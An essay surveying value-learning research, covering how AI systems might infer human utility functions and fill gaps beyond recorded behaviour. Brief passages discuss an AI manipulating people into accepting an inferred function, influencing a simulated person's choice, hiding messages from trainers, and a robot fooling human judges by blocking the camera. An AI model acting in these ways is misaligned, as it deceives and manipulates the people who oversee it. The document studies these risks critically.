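Even if the error model were perfect and every value in the fitted function were real, the function would have gaps. Some outcomes are missing from the behavioural record, such as the flood and the ferry that the commuter has never encountered. Elsewhere the record contains two values but doesn't show which one the person would put first. A man may look after his father and his daughter for years without ever having to choose between them. An AI that maximises the function will act on some number in both kinds of gap, so the builder needs a reason to trust that number.

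### Equal fit, different advice

Suppose a man has chosen a vegetarian dish over a meat dish on all 60 recorded occasions. A restaurant now offers cultured meat, which a laboratory grows from cells without killing an animal. One candidate function subtracts 10 points for eating meat, and another subtracts 10 points for eating a meal that required killing an animal. Both fit his 60 choices equally well, because every meat dish he turned down required killing an animal, but only the first subtracts points for cultured meat.

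Suppose the function about meat takes 8 bits to write and the function about animals takes 20. With a complexity limit of 15 bits, the program can only choose the function about meat. With a limit of 30 bits, the two functions tie, and the program needs a tie-breaking rule. If that rule penalises length, the function about meat wins by 12 bits, and another thousand such meals wouldn't change that margin. The AI will then keep cultured meat away from him, which is right if he dislikes the taste of meat and wrong if he cares about animals.

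Sezener proposed inferring a person's rewards by favouring short programs. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) saw no obvious way for the inferred rewards to cover new situations, unless they happened to generalise as a human would.

The complexity limit is a better guide when the recorded choices reflect the same value in many different situations. If the man also avoids leather shoes and sweets made with gelatine, a function that lists the products one by one needs about 24 bits, while the function about animals still needs 20. The function about animals is now the simpler one, and it covers cultured meat correctly if animals are what he cares about.

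### Familiar choices in a changed world

A person's behaviour can also fail to reveal how she values the different outcomes of something she does every day. Suppose fog hides the commuter's lake on one morning in ten, and she can't tell beforehand which mornings. Her choices show what a trip by the lake is worth to her on average, say 5.4 minutes of driving, but not what it is worth on clear mornings and foggy ones separately.

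| Worth of a clear morning | Worth of a foggy morning | Average now | Average if nine mornings in ten are foggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 8.6 |

All three functions fit her choices on the hundred mornings. If the climate changes, the top one ranks the motorway higher because the lake road takes four minutes longer. The other two still rank the lake road higher.

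Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. For any values assigned to the actions whose possible results have changed in probability, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives those actions exactly those values in the new world. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as the commuter's do. Even unlimited data doesn't rule out these reward functions, and it also leaves the reward undetermined in any situation that nobody could have reached. Skalse and colleagues conclude that in a very different environment, the learned function depends mostly on the program's inductive bias, its built-in preference among explanations that fit equally well. In best-fit value learning, that bias is the preference for short functions.

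Rawat and Rust describe a function that always fits perfectly under the noisily rational model. It rewards each action with the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, so the commuter's lake road gets −0.22 and the motorway −1.61. Like the function that encoded the robot's route out of the old building, this one leaves out the reason for the choice, so it would still give the lake road the higher reward if roadworks made it half an hour slower.

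One remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in every situation is known. If that assumption is wrong, Rawat and Rust warn, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly but its predictions will fail. Watching the person in a second environment is safer. They cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the rewards up to a constant. For the commuter, a few weeks in a foggier season would be enough to distinguish the three rows of the table. But a builder can't watch anyone in an environment that doesn't exist yet. Some predictions are the same under every function that fits, so a builder can rely on those without knowing which function is right.

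### Values inferred from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of a scorpion in his bedroom. He values not having one there, but he has never had to run away from one, so his behaviour doesn't reveal this value. He treats a value as an outcome paired with the number a person would give it if she encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. The value generalization problem is to predict all these pairs from the few that behaviour reveals. The problem gets worse as an AI becomes more capable, because a program that only picks the next song has to predict how people value songs, while one that could cause a new kind of catastrophe has to predict how people would feel about that.

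People make such predictions all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is highly confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values health, and a scorpion threatens it. De Font-Reaulx argues that many values derive from more basic ones in this way, through beliefs about cause and effect, and that an AI could infer them by the same route. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

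V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(*o*) is the intrinsic value of *o*, meaning what it is worth apart from its consequences, and the sum runs over the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects. The impact on each is the difference that *o* makes to its expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | o) + V(¬x) · P(¬x | o)] − [V(x) · P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x) · P(¬x | ¬o)].

P is the person's own estimate of the probabilities, and ¬ means "not".

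His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and not having it is worth 0, that she puts her risk of flu at 0.3 without the vaccine and 0.1 with it, and that being vaccinated has no intrinsic value. Then

V(vaccinated) = (−10 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9) − (−10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7) = −1 + 3 = 2.

If she were already immune, the vaccine would not change her risk, so it would be worth nothing. If the sore arm bothered her by half a point, r would be −0.5 and the total would be 1.5.

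The probabilities have to describe what vaccination causes. If careful people get vaccinated and also wash their hands more, vaccinated people will catch less flu even when the vaccine is useless. De Font-Reaulx therefore says that a full version of the formula should use the chance that Miriam would catch flu if she were vaccinated, whatever kind of person she is.

The program can also work backwards from the value of an action to the value of an outcome it affects. If Miriam's behaviour shows that vaccination is worth 2 to her, and she believes that it lowers her risk of flu by 0.2, then flu must be worth −10 to her. The program can use that number to value things she has never seen. For example, a nasal spray invented next year that cut her risk from 0.3 to 0.05 would be worth 2.5.

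### What a plain utility function leaves out

De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected this kind of inference because they represent human values with utility functions. A utility function can give vaccination 2 points and flu −10, but it can't record that Miriam values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. Suppose a program infers from her getting vaccinated that vaccination itself is worth 2 points. An AI using that function would give the new spray no value, and would favour vaccinating her against a strain that had died out.

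This criticism applies more to how people use utility functions than to the functions themselves. If the function gives −10 to flu and 0 to everything else, and comes with a model of what causes flu, an AI can work out the 2 points itself. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this, since some of its methods combine a reward function with a model of the world. But the program still needs a reason to put the reward on flu, because putting it on vaccination explains the visit to the clinic equally well.

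A complexity limit can provide that reason. If Miriam also washes her hands on the train and avoids a coughing friend, a function that rewards each habit separately might need 24 bits. One that penalises flu might need only 8 if the AI's world model already describes how flu spreads. The limit then has to cover only basic values, which somewhat eases the concern about how complex human values are.

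The same pressure towards brevity can also remove things that people value. Someone who took up running for her health may come to love it, and a function that rewarded only health would let an AI replace her morning run with a pill. Sotala defines values as concepts that people have come to associate with rewards, and he expects some of them to keep their appeal after the original reward has gone. To distinguish these from values that still depend on their original reasons, the program needs data on what the runner does once running no longer makes her healthier.

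Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, turns the idea that value passes from effects back to causes into a rule for utility functions. The rule is that once we fix a thing's direct effects, the value it adds can depend only on its own causes. For example, an antibiotic relieves symptoms but can cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. The risk factor therefore matters when a doctor is deciding whether to give the drug. If we assume that the patient will have the reaction, or that she won't, the risk factor no longer affects the drug's value. The risk factor should also stop affecting that value if researchers discover that it doesn't cause the reaction.

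With this rule, an AI that learns something new about causes can revise only the terms for things whose direct effects have changed. The rule also leaves fewer values to learn. For 20 yes-or-no facts, a function without structure needs a value for each of about a million combinations. If each fact has at most three direct effects, the rule requires at most 320 values, by Vassend's bound.

Vassend suggests using the rule to narrow the candidate functions in inverse reinforcement learning, but leaves that for future work. The rule fails if the AI's causal model omits an effect that two things share. For example, someone may judge orange juice and a medicine separately, then learn that taking them together causes a nasty side effect. Such omissions are likely with new technology, which is also where people would most want to extend a function beyond recorded behaviour.

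### Whose beliefs about cause and effect?

De Font-Reaulx's formula takes Miriam's basic values and beliefs as inputs, and the program has to infer both. If it gets a basic value wrong, it will also misjudge everything connected with that value. For example, a program that has mistakenly counted lottery tickets among a woman's values will conclude that she would also like more tills with ticket displays.

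Beliefs are hard to infer from choices even when the choices are perfectly rational. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness and may recover within a year. Suppose an insurance policy costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent to buying it. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she must believe he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. But she might value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If money would be worth six times as much to her in that case, the same indifference means she believes his chance is 60 per cent.

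This works for any pair of beliefs. Let μ(*s*) be the probability that a person gives to a state of the world *s*, and u_s her utility in that state. Replace μ with some other belief μ′ that rules nothing out, and rescale the utilities:

u′_s = (μ(s) / μ′(s)) · u_s.

Each state now contributes exactly as much to every expected value as it did before, so every choice stays the same.

Tsakas proposes a way round the problem. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial and has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once the wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which one he got, so her bets on which it was can reveal her beliefs without distortion. Say the bets show that she would think it 60 per cent likely that he had the drug if he recovers, and 20 per cent likely if he doesn't. Her overall estimate of his chance of recovery must then be 75 per cent, the average of 90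 per cent with the drug and 60 per cent with the placebo. The placebo figure is what she would believe if there were no trial, so money must be worth six times as much to her if he recovers. The method replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend, but it depends on specially arranged bets, which are rare in everyday behaviour.

Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs matters even when an observer knows its goal exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this for AI agents rather than people. In its example, a medical AI has learned precisely how well two treatments work, and now must treat patients who all take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the world fit everything seen so far equally well. In one, treatment A succeeds with 20 per cent of the new patients and B with 80 per cent; in the other,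 A succeeds with 80 per cent and B with 40 per cent. An observer who can't tell which model the AI has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Behaviour still restricts the advantage that the AI sees in B to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues prove when a range like this is enough to rule out a decision. A value learner could use ranges in the same way. If a new outcome is worth more than zero under every set of beliefs that fits the person's behaviour, the learner doesn't need to know which set she holds.

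Suppose Miriam wrongly thinks that the vaccine would increase her risk of flu from 0.3 to 0.4. Vaccination is worth −1 given her beliefs and 2 given the true risks. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these values an AI should act on, and gives the similar case of a man who smokes only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. Miriam's own beliefs are right for predicting what she will do, and the true risks are better for keeping her well. But an AI that always used the true risks would work to get her vaccinated against her will, and she may also value making her own medical decisions. A function that stores the value of flu separately from her beliefs about flu at least shows that there is a disagreement to resolve, which a single value of −1 for vaccination would hide.

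### Goods that no other value explains

The formula can derive a value for a new outcome only from things the person already values. For someone who has never heard music, it would derive the value of a concert from the company and the evening out. Any value the music itself would have for her belongs in r(*o*), and the formula doesn't supply it.

Other people's behaviour sometimes can. Spotify predicts what a listener will think of unfamiliar bands from her own history and from patterns among other listeners. Earp and colleagues propose a similar system for predicting the wishes of patients who can't speak for themselves. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work for everything people care about. Many values depend on personal circumstances that few others share, and for things that have never happened there is nobody to learn from. The two methods fail in different places:

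| New outcome | Prediction from similar people | Derivation from her other values |
|---|---|---|
| A song by a band she hasn't heard | Good | Poor, because she likes music for its own sake |
| A scorpion in her bedroom | Good | Good |
| A catastrophe without precedent | No one to compare | Good, if it would destroy things she values |
| A new kind of experience, worth having in itself | No one to compare | Nothing to derive it from |

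Both methods give the right answer about the scorpion, so the example of Macron's cousin is weak evidence that people predict values by deriving them. A commenter under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that people infer one another's goals by simulating them on very similar hardware. De Font-Reaulx might be confident about the cousin because he imagines finding the scorpion himself.

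For the last row of the table, Sotala suggests modelling how much reward the person would get from living in the new circumstances. He would count enjoyment and give less weight to craving, because the brain produces the two by different processes and people can crave things they don't like. The model could show that someone who has never heard music would love it, but it would also give a high score to rewiring her brain for pleasure. As a safeguard, Sotala suggests checking whether she would approve of the AI doing that, given her present values. This works for brain surgery, which most people already have views about, but her present values may not cover a sufficiently strange plan.

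### Conflicts the record leaves open

A utility function puts everything on one scale, so it can compare two values even if the person has never had to choose between them. The man with a father and a daughter may have given up a day's pay to take his father to hospital, and the same again to see his daughter in a play. A function fitted to those choices gives the two occasions about the same utility. That is useful for deciding between another hospital visit and another play, but it is poor evidence about whether he should spend his old age living near his father or his daughter, because the record contains no choice with stakes that large.

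The record can also include the conflict without showing how he wants it resolved. Suppose the two have needed him on the same Saturday 100 times, and he went to his daughter on 51 of them. The best-fit function would assign slightly higher utility to going to her, and an AI that maximised it would send him to her every time. He may have meant to be fair to both, but a function that scores each Saturday separately can't express that.

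Some conflicts between intuitions may have no predetermined answer. Sotala draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who describes people for whom abortion feels wrong when they think about the fetus and right when they think about the woman. They go back and forth until one side feels right. Sotala suspects that the losing intuition may then weaken, and if it also bears on another dilemma, the order in which a person considers the two could determine what she concludes about both. Two completed functions could therefore differ even if they started from the same record of the same person.

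Sotala sees an opportunity in this. If someone could arrive at several different sets of final values, an AI might nudge her towards the set that is easiest to satisfy, as long as her current values permit it. That condition is very important, because an AI that scores well by satisfying people's values always has a reason to prefer people who are easily satisfied.

### When the concepts change

American law once held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Sotala uses the effect of aeroplanes on this law to show how a change in the world can upset the concepts in which people state their values. Before flight, a function could describe ownership with a map. Afterwards, it needed a third dimension, and the old cases didn't determine how to add one. Ownership could extend upwards for ever or stop at some height, and both rules fit people's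 earlier behaviour equally well. A preference for simpler functions favours the first rule, because it doesn't need to specify a height. Congress instead declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision.

Sotala suggests that they may have chosen this because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. A program could have made that judgment if it had learned why people want ownership to extend indefinitely upwards, but not if it had learned only that they want this. If owners care about quiet, privacy and room to build, a plane affects all three at 30 metres but none of them at 10,000 metres. De Font-Reaulx's formula therefore handles some changes of concept as well as new outcomes, as long as the basic values stay the same.

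Appealing to a deeper value helps less when the concept that changes is part of a basic value. A woman who cares about her sister for the sister's own sake has never needed to decide what counts as her sister. If a machine could make an exact copy of the sister, the function would have to give the copy's health either the same weight as the sister's or a different one, and there may be no deeper value to determine which.

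Research on emotions suggests which concepts might still apply as the world changes. People feel sad when they judge that they have lost something they valued, and Sotala quotes psychologists who say that sadness can follow events with nothing physical in common, such as a parent's death or a child's birth. The same judgment applies to inventions that don't exist yet. A function written in terms of loss or danger could therefore cover more future outcomes than one written in terms of objects. It would still have to specify what each person would count as a loss.

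An AI may also change the concepts just by understanding the world differently from the people it learned from. Another commenter under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* concludes that researchers should first work out how people revise their values when their picture of the world changes, and then derive the utility function from that. An AI could then predict what landowners, or the sister, would probably come to accept, but not whether they would be right to accept it, which is a normative question.

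## Can reflection, questions or correction complete an imperfect fit?

Aeroplanes made people reconsider the purpose of owning land, and nobody's earlier behaviour showed the rule they settled on. A builder could try to fill other gaps in a fitted utility function with the results of similar reflection. The AI could predict what a person would conclude after long reflection, use her preferences about her own preferences, or ask her about cases as they come up.

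### Defining the goal as the outcome of reflection

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI its values without spelling them out. As *Indirect normativity* explains, the builder might refer to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* applies the idea to one person. She may have a utility function, but she doesn't know it, and it probably has no simple description. She can still define the utility of a world *w* as

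U(w) = how good she would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

A utility function can be defined as whatever a person would value after reflection. This definition takes one line to write however complex her values are, because her reflection supplies the detail, so it would meet almost any complexity limit. But a program wouldn't find it by fitting her behaviour, because people often act before they have thought, so other functions match their actions better. The builder has to choose this definition, on the normative assumption that a person's considered judgment is the right standard.

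*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) made the definition precise enough to write as a program. The program simulates a person who thinks for a very long time in a virtual environment, then enters a utility function at a terminal. The AI's goal is to maximise whatever function she would enter. Running the program would take far too long, so the AI acts on its best estimate of the result. For example, it could be confident without any simulation that she wouldn't ask for a world without people.

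Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely stated goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The program needs a description of the person. Someone could write it by hand with a great deal of neuroscience, or the AI could build it from observations. Building it from observations again means fitting a model to behaviour, but this fit is easier because the model only has to predict what the person would do. Researchers can check predictions in a way that they can't check a division of her behaviour into values and mistakes.

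Someone also has to design the virtual environment. Nobody has thought alone for a thousand years, and a person who tried might go mad or talk herself into something absurd. There is no standard way to make a person cleverer or better informed, so the designer has to decide which changes to allow. If the order in which the person considers two dilemmas can change her answers to both, as Sotala suspects, the designer's choices partly determine the utility function that the person enters.

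One reader worried that the AI could influence which function the simulated person enters. If she considers what an AI would do with her function, the AI's policy affects what she enters, and the AI would gain if she entered something easy to maximise. The reply was that the AI has no such influence if the simulated process doesn't take the AI into account.

Even a complete description of the utility function might not be enough to train an AI. Christiano gave the example of a person who would be very unhappy with a text that contained a hidden message, but who can't tell a hidden message from random characters. The AI's trainers would know exactly what she objected to, but they couldn't reliably penalise such texts. Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an AI to maximise a function defined so abstractly.

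### Finding the results of deliberation in behaviour

Kosoy argued that a good enough method of inferring utility functions would recover what a person would choose after long deliberation, without anyone having to design a setting for that deliberation. Her example of a patient who trusts homeopathy until she has time to think shows how this could work. In the full version, the trial may favour either pill, and the patient may realise on reflection that the trial is a good guide or that it favours the wrong pill.

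| Has she had time to think? | The trial favours | She takes |
|---|---|---|
| No | Conventional medicine | The homeopathic pill |
| No | Homeopathy | The homeopathic pill |
| Yes, and finds that the trial is a good guide | Conventional medicine | The conventional pill |
| Yes, and finds that the trial is a good guide | Homeopathy | The homeopathic pill |
| Yes, and finds that the trial points the wrong way | Conventional medicine | The homeopathic pill |
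| Yes, and finds that the trial points the wrong way | Homeopathy | The conventional pill |

A utility function that rewards homeopathic pills for their own sake predicts four of these six choices. One that rewards taking whatever the trial favours predicts three. One that rewards taking the pill that works predicts all six when combined with her initial belief.

Suppose the trial favours conventional medicine, and she has no time to think in 95 of 100 illnesses. A noisily rational fit that ignored her beliefs would treat the five conventional pills she took as mistakes.

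Kosoy's method gives the 95 hurried choices little weight. In her example, the trial can't be wrong, but the patient doesn't know that until she thinks. When she decides in a hurry, 90 per cent of her confidence is in an impossible world where the trial favours conventional medicine and homeopathy works anyway. Her considered choices are therefore better evidence of what she wants in the real world than her hurried ones, which mostly show what she wants in the impossible one.

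An observer who had only her record would see two of the six situations, those in which the trial favours conventional medicine and is a good guide. Her choices in those two would also fit a woman who likes homeopathic pills when she is rushed and conventional ones when she isn't. Her choices in the other four would rule out that explanation, but some of those situations depend on discoveries that nobody could ever make. So the example works for an observer who knows or can predict her complete policy, but it proves much less for one who has only watched her.

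Wei Dai, a regular participant in these discussions, asked Kosoy how her method would handle values that depend on unsolved philosophical problems. He imagined a scientist studying an alien species, the Zerg, many of whom believe their values depend on such problems. The scientist could wait for the Zerg to solve them, work out an algorithm for philosophical reasoning, apply her own philosophical ability, learn to philosophise by imitating the Zerg, or upload some Zerg into a computer and simulate them until they solve the problems. He asked which of these approaches Kosoy's method resembled.

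Kosoy thought simulation was the closest, which makes her method similar to Christiano's. In her example, the Zerg hold "rubes" sacred and abhor "bleggs". They agree that red cubes are rubes and that blue egg-shaped objects are bleggs, but they disagree about blue cubes. If they would conclude, given enough time, that blue cubes are rubes, Kosoy would give blue cubes a positive value now. She would treat the Zerg as uncertain about a logical fact, just as the patient was uncertain about medicine.

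The pill works or fails whatever the patient concludes, so her deliberation can be right or wrong. But whether a blue cube is a rube depends only on the Zerg's rules for using the word. If every way of reasoning from those rules leads to the same conclusion, an AI can work it out. If one school of Zerg would say yes after a year of deliberation and no after ten, the builder has to choose how long they deliberate, which is the kind of choice Kosoy hoped to avoid.

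Christiano, the critic who asked what Kosoy's method would recover from a committee, made a similar point. He couldn't see how to use the members' actual decisions to infer a compromise they hadn't yet reached, except by working out how they would reflect and then running that reflection. Kosoy answered that an irrational committee is no different in principle from an irrational person, and offered the pill example as her model of both.

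Her answer is persuasive when the members want the same thing and disagree only about facts. But when they want different things, their bargain may depend on who speaks first or tires soonest, so the committee's past decisions needn't determine the outcome. Likewise, a man's past choices needn't determine how he would choose between his father and his daughter if he has never had to do so on a question as large as where to live. When he decides, he may be forming a new preference.

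They also disagreed about whether anyone could build Kosoy's method. She proposed to create artificial agents with known utility functions, let them act in simulated worlds, train a program to recover the functions from the behaviour, and then apply the program to people. The artificial agents would provide correct answers to train on, which real people can't. Christiano replied that the program would learn to recover human utility functions only if it couldn't tell the artificial agents from humans. A program can detect that people solve sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve one as they do, so the agents would need most human abilities. He expected that people would have to solve alignment before they could build such agents.

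Kosoy answered that the agents need only be as complex as the AI's model of people, which would be easy if that model were crude. But she agreed that an AI has to model people fairly well to understand their values, and the better its model, the closer the invented agents come to the abilities that Christiano said nobody could yet provide.

### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong's research agenda makes asking what kind of person someone wants to be a central part of inferring their preferences, while neither Kosoy nor Christiano needs to ask this. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring but people build in the right assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't reveal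 preferences, so Armstrong looks for them in people's mental models.

Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect within a person's own mental model. Examples include "I wish I was rich" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each partial preference has a weight for how strongly the person holds it. He acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

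People have few partial preferences in mind at any moment, so the AI has to work out how they would answer questions. But questions can create preferences they didn't already have, especially if the questioner has a stake in the answers. Armstrong therefore allows only "one-step hypotheticals", brief questions that disturb the person's usual state of mind as little as possible. He also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious.

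The AI then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to cover all possible worlds, puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up. Some concepts won't extend on their own. A preference for "natural" products has no clear meaning in a world where factories can copy anything, but people associate "natural" with healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those concepts still apply there.

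Preferences about preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, adjust the weights before the final sum. They could settle a question that the woman's 200 recorded choices left open. Suppose that when she sees a lottery ticket at the till, her wish to buy it has a weight of 3 and her wish to keep the money has a weight of 2. She also wishes displays didn't tempt her, which halves the first weight to 1.5, so the final function favours keeping the money. Another woman might buy the same tickets and be glad she still lets herself daydream. Her meta-preference would raise the weight of 3 on buying, and the function would favour the tickets.

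Meta-preferences can also conflict or refer to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so a rule that favoured simple preferences would strengthen it. Armstrong starts from a fixed method of combining preferences, which meta-preferences can modify only in specified ways. He then orders the meta-preferences so that each acts only on those below it, and leaves out any that refer to one another in a circle. The builder still chooses the starting method, and Armstrong hopes that the choice won't matter much.

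One commenter doubted that current methods could get from partial to full preferences. The commenter valued positive conscious experiences, but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this, and said that the problem belonged to an earlier stage, where the AI works out what the symbols in a person's head refer to. The problem is no easier at that stage, because someone who can't say which systems are conscious hasn't settled what their symbol for conscious experience refers to.

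*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* gives another reason to be wary of meta-preferences. People often endorse principles for reasoning about values that would be disastrous if applied, so each additional layer of such reasoning makes an untrusted AI less trustworthy. For example, a man might sincerely say that he should care about everyone equally, but be horrified by an AI that therefore gave less weight to his daughter's welfare.

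Armstrong argues in defence that the sum includes all of a person's preferences, among them a strong one against disaster. He gives the example of an AI that knows people dislike pain and ends all meaningful human contact because it is sometimes painful. We can see that this would violate most people's other preferences, and he argues that a smart AI would see it too. So even a poor approximation to the ideal function might avoid the worst outcomes. But the argument covers only disasters that people would recognise, and an AI could also bring one about slowly, with every step acceptable to the people who took it.

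He gave the agenda at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI, and a 95 per cent chance of producing some ideas that would be very useful elsewhere. He also suggested that an AI might have to manipulate people subtly into accepting the finished function, because they would rebel against a machine that told them what they truly wanted. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the function instead, since they would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The commenter's position seems better, because a person's rejection of the function is evidence that it is wrong.

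### Asking as cases arise

An AI that waits for cases to come up doesn't need a complete function beforehand. A commenter under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* proposed that the AI find every reasonable way of extending what it has learned, construct cases on which the extensions disagree, and ask the person about them until few extensions remain. Machine learning researchers call this active learning. For the man who chose 60 vegetarian dishes, the useful question is whether he would eat meat grown without killing an animal, because his answer would distinguish between two functions that fit thousands of ordinary meals equally well.

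The reply in the comments was that people's answers about cases far from everyday life can't be trusted, because people contradict themselves, haven't had enough time to think, and sometimes say foolish things to protect their self-image. Asking people also doesn't remove the need for an error model, because extending their answers to new cases is a different task from improving on them. A program that has learned to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary might correctly extend the pattern to 33. But if the examples contain errors, the program needs a model of how the people who wrote them go wrong in order to work out what they meant.

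The commenter answered that if no human judgment is good enough to guide an AI, people can't be trusted to build one properly either, and there is no hope. That shows the process has to rely on people somewhere, but not that it has to rely on their quick answers. A builder could reasonably trust someone's judgment after a month's thought more than her reply to a question on a screen.

People can also correct an AI after seeing what it does. In *Goodhart*, the last of five posts on value learning, alignment researcher Charlie Steiner gives the example of dolphins that learn to tear rubbish into smaller pieces because their trainers reward them for each piece. The trainers could stop this by inspecting the whole pool before giving a reward. Steiner says such checks work while people understand what the AI is doing and fail dramatically when they don't. In one experiment, human judges rewarded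 a robot for grasping a ball when it had only placed its hand between the ball and the camera.

A commenter under *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asked for a more basic change, in which the AI would treat everything it infers as "interim" values. These are what people want while they are still working out what they really want, so the AI shouldn't commit too strongly to them. Shah replied that uncertainty about the utility function, combined with the assumption that people make systematic mistakes, might be enough. He added that the problem seemed hard and that nobody had tackled it.

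He leaned towards giving up AIs that maximise the expected value of an explicit utility function. He mentioned a step in that direction, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and a robot together optimise some utility function, but the robot doesn't maximise one explicitly written inside it.

### Uncertainty and weaker optimisation

It is natural to think that an AI which knows it might be wrong will be careful. Suppose the AI thinks it 70 per cent likely that the vegetarian man cares about animals, in which case a cultured-meat dish is worth 5 points to him, and 30 per cent likely that he dislikes meat, in which case it is worth −10. His usual dish is worth 0. Serving the new one has an expected value of

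0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−10) = 0.5.

If asking him subtracts 1 point for annoyance, and the AI then serves the dish only if he would like it, the expected value of asking is 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, so the AI asks. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to consult him that a single best-fit function would not.

Shah points out in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that this reason runs out. Imagine that the AI has updated on all the information there is. It may still be unsure, perhaps because the man doesn't know the answer himself. For any action, the expected value over all the candidate functions is the same as the expected value of one averaged function,

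ū(o) = Σ P(u | D) · u(o),

where *D* is all the evidence and the sum runs over the candidates. An AI that maximises expected utility now maximises ū, and every problem with maximising a single function returns. Here ū gives cultured meat half a point, so the AI serves it.

Like Oesterheld's formula, averaging gives weight to possibilities that a single best fit ignores, so it still has some value. But the weights come from the error model. In the earlier example, the function that included the lottery tickets totalled 149 bits and the function without them totalled 162. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, the AI gives the first about 8,000 times the probability of the second. Another 200 choices at the same rates would raise this ratio to about two trillion. The AI would soon see no point in asking about the tickets. Shah adds that most researchers don't regard uncertainty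 as a solution to this problem, though they find it helpful for other reasons.

Another approach is to assume that the function is somewhat wrong and optimise it less. A satisficing AI stops at a plan that is good enough. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those people might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

Suppose people are equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, and the fitted function gives the highest score to one that would be a disaster. A maximiser always picks that plan, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10 per cent does so one time in a hundred. In general, this quantilizer takes any action at most ten times as often as people would, so the expected harm is at most ten times what their own choices would cause. The plans people propose also reflect some of the values that the function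 leaves out. For example, people who care about their sisters rarely propose plans that neglect them.

The protection weakens with repetition. Over 100 independent decisions like this one, the chance of picking a disaster at least once is 63 per cent. The protection also depends on choosing from what people would do anyway, so the AI gives up plans that nobody would have thought of. A quantilizer limits the damage from a wrong answer while somebody looks for a better one, but it doesn't fill any gap itself.

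### Is there a correct function to find?

More fundamentally, all these methods could fail because people may have no correct utility function for the AI to approximate. Steiner takes this view. His series is about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it. For example, schools that did everything to raise scores on a 100-question test would end up teaching those 100 answers. In value learning, the law usually means that an inferred function close to a person's true values will diverge from them when a powerful AI maximises it.

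Steiner rejects that account's assumption that a person has true values. A person is a physical system, and anyone inferring preferences from it has to decide what counts as the person, how to interpret her contradictions and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions lead to different values. Even complete knowledge of her brain leaves room for several sets of values, which can all be acceptable models of her rather than competing guesses about one hidden truth.

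In *Goodhart*, inferred values can therefore be compared only with other inferred values. One model of the woman at the till treats the tickets as something she likes, and another treats them as a habit. In an ordinary week, this difference affects only how to spend the price of a ticket. If an AI has a vast budget, the models differ on most of what it should buy. Steiner describes this as the models diverging from each other, whereas the usual account is that one of them diverges from the truth.

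Steiner then restates what a value learner should avoid: modelling people in ways they would disapprove of, settling disagreements between models in ways they would dislike, and pushing the world into conditions where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. He doesn't expect to find a wonderful future in the strange cases where the models disagree. The goal is to learn how people want to be modelled. The AI has to infer that too, so the method refers to itself, which he considers acceptable.

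One reader objected that the difficulties on Steiner's list show only that good values are hard to infer, not that none exist. The reader added that Goodhart's law already describes the best case, in which people do have true values, so the problem is worse if they don't. Steiner replied that he was challenging the assumption of a unique standard for judging the AI and looking for a way to talk about misalignment without one. Another commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent things. An AI that avoids unfamiliar situations can't help much in those cases.

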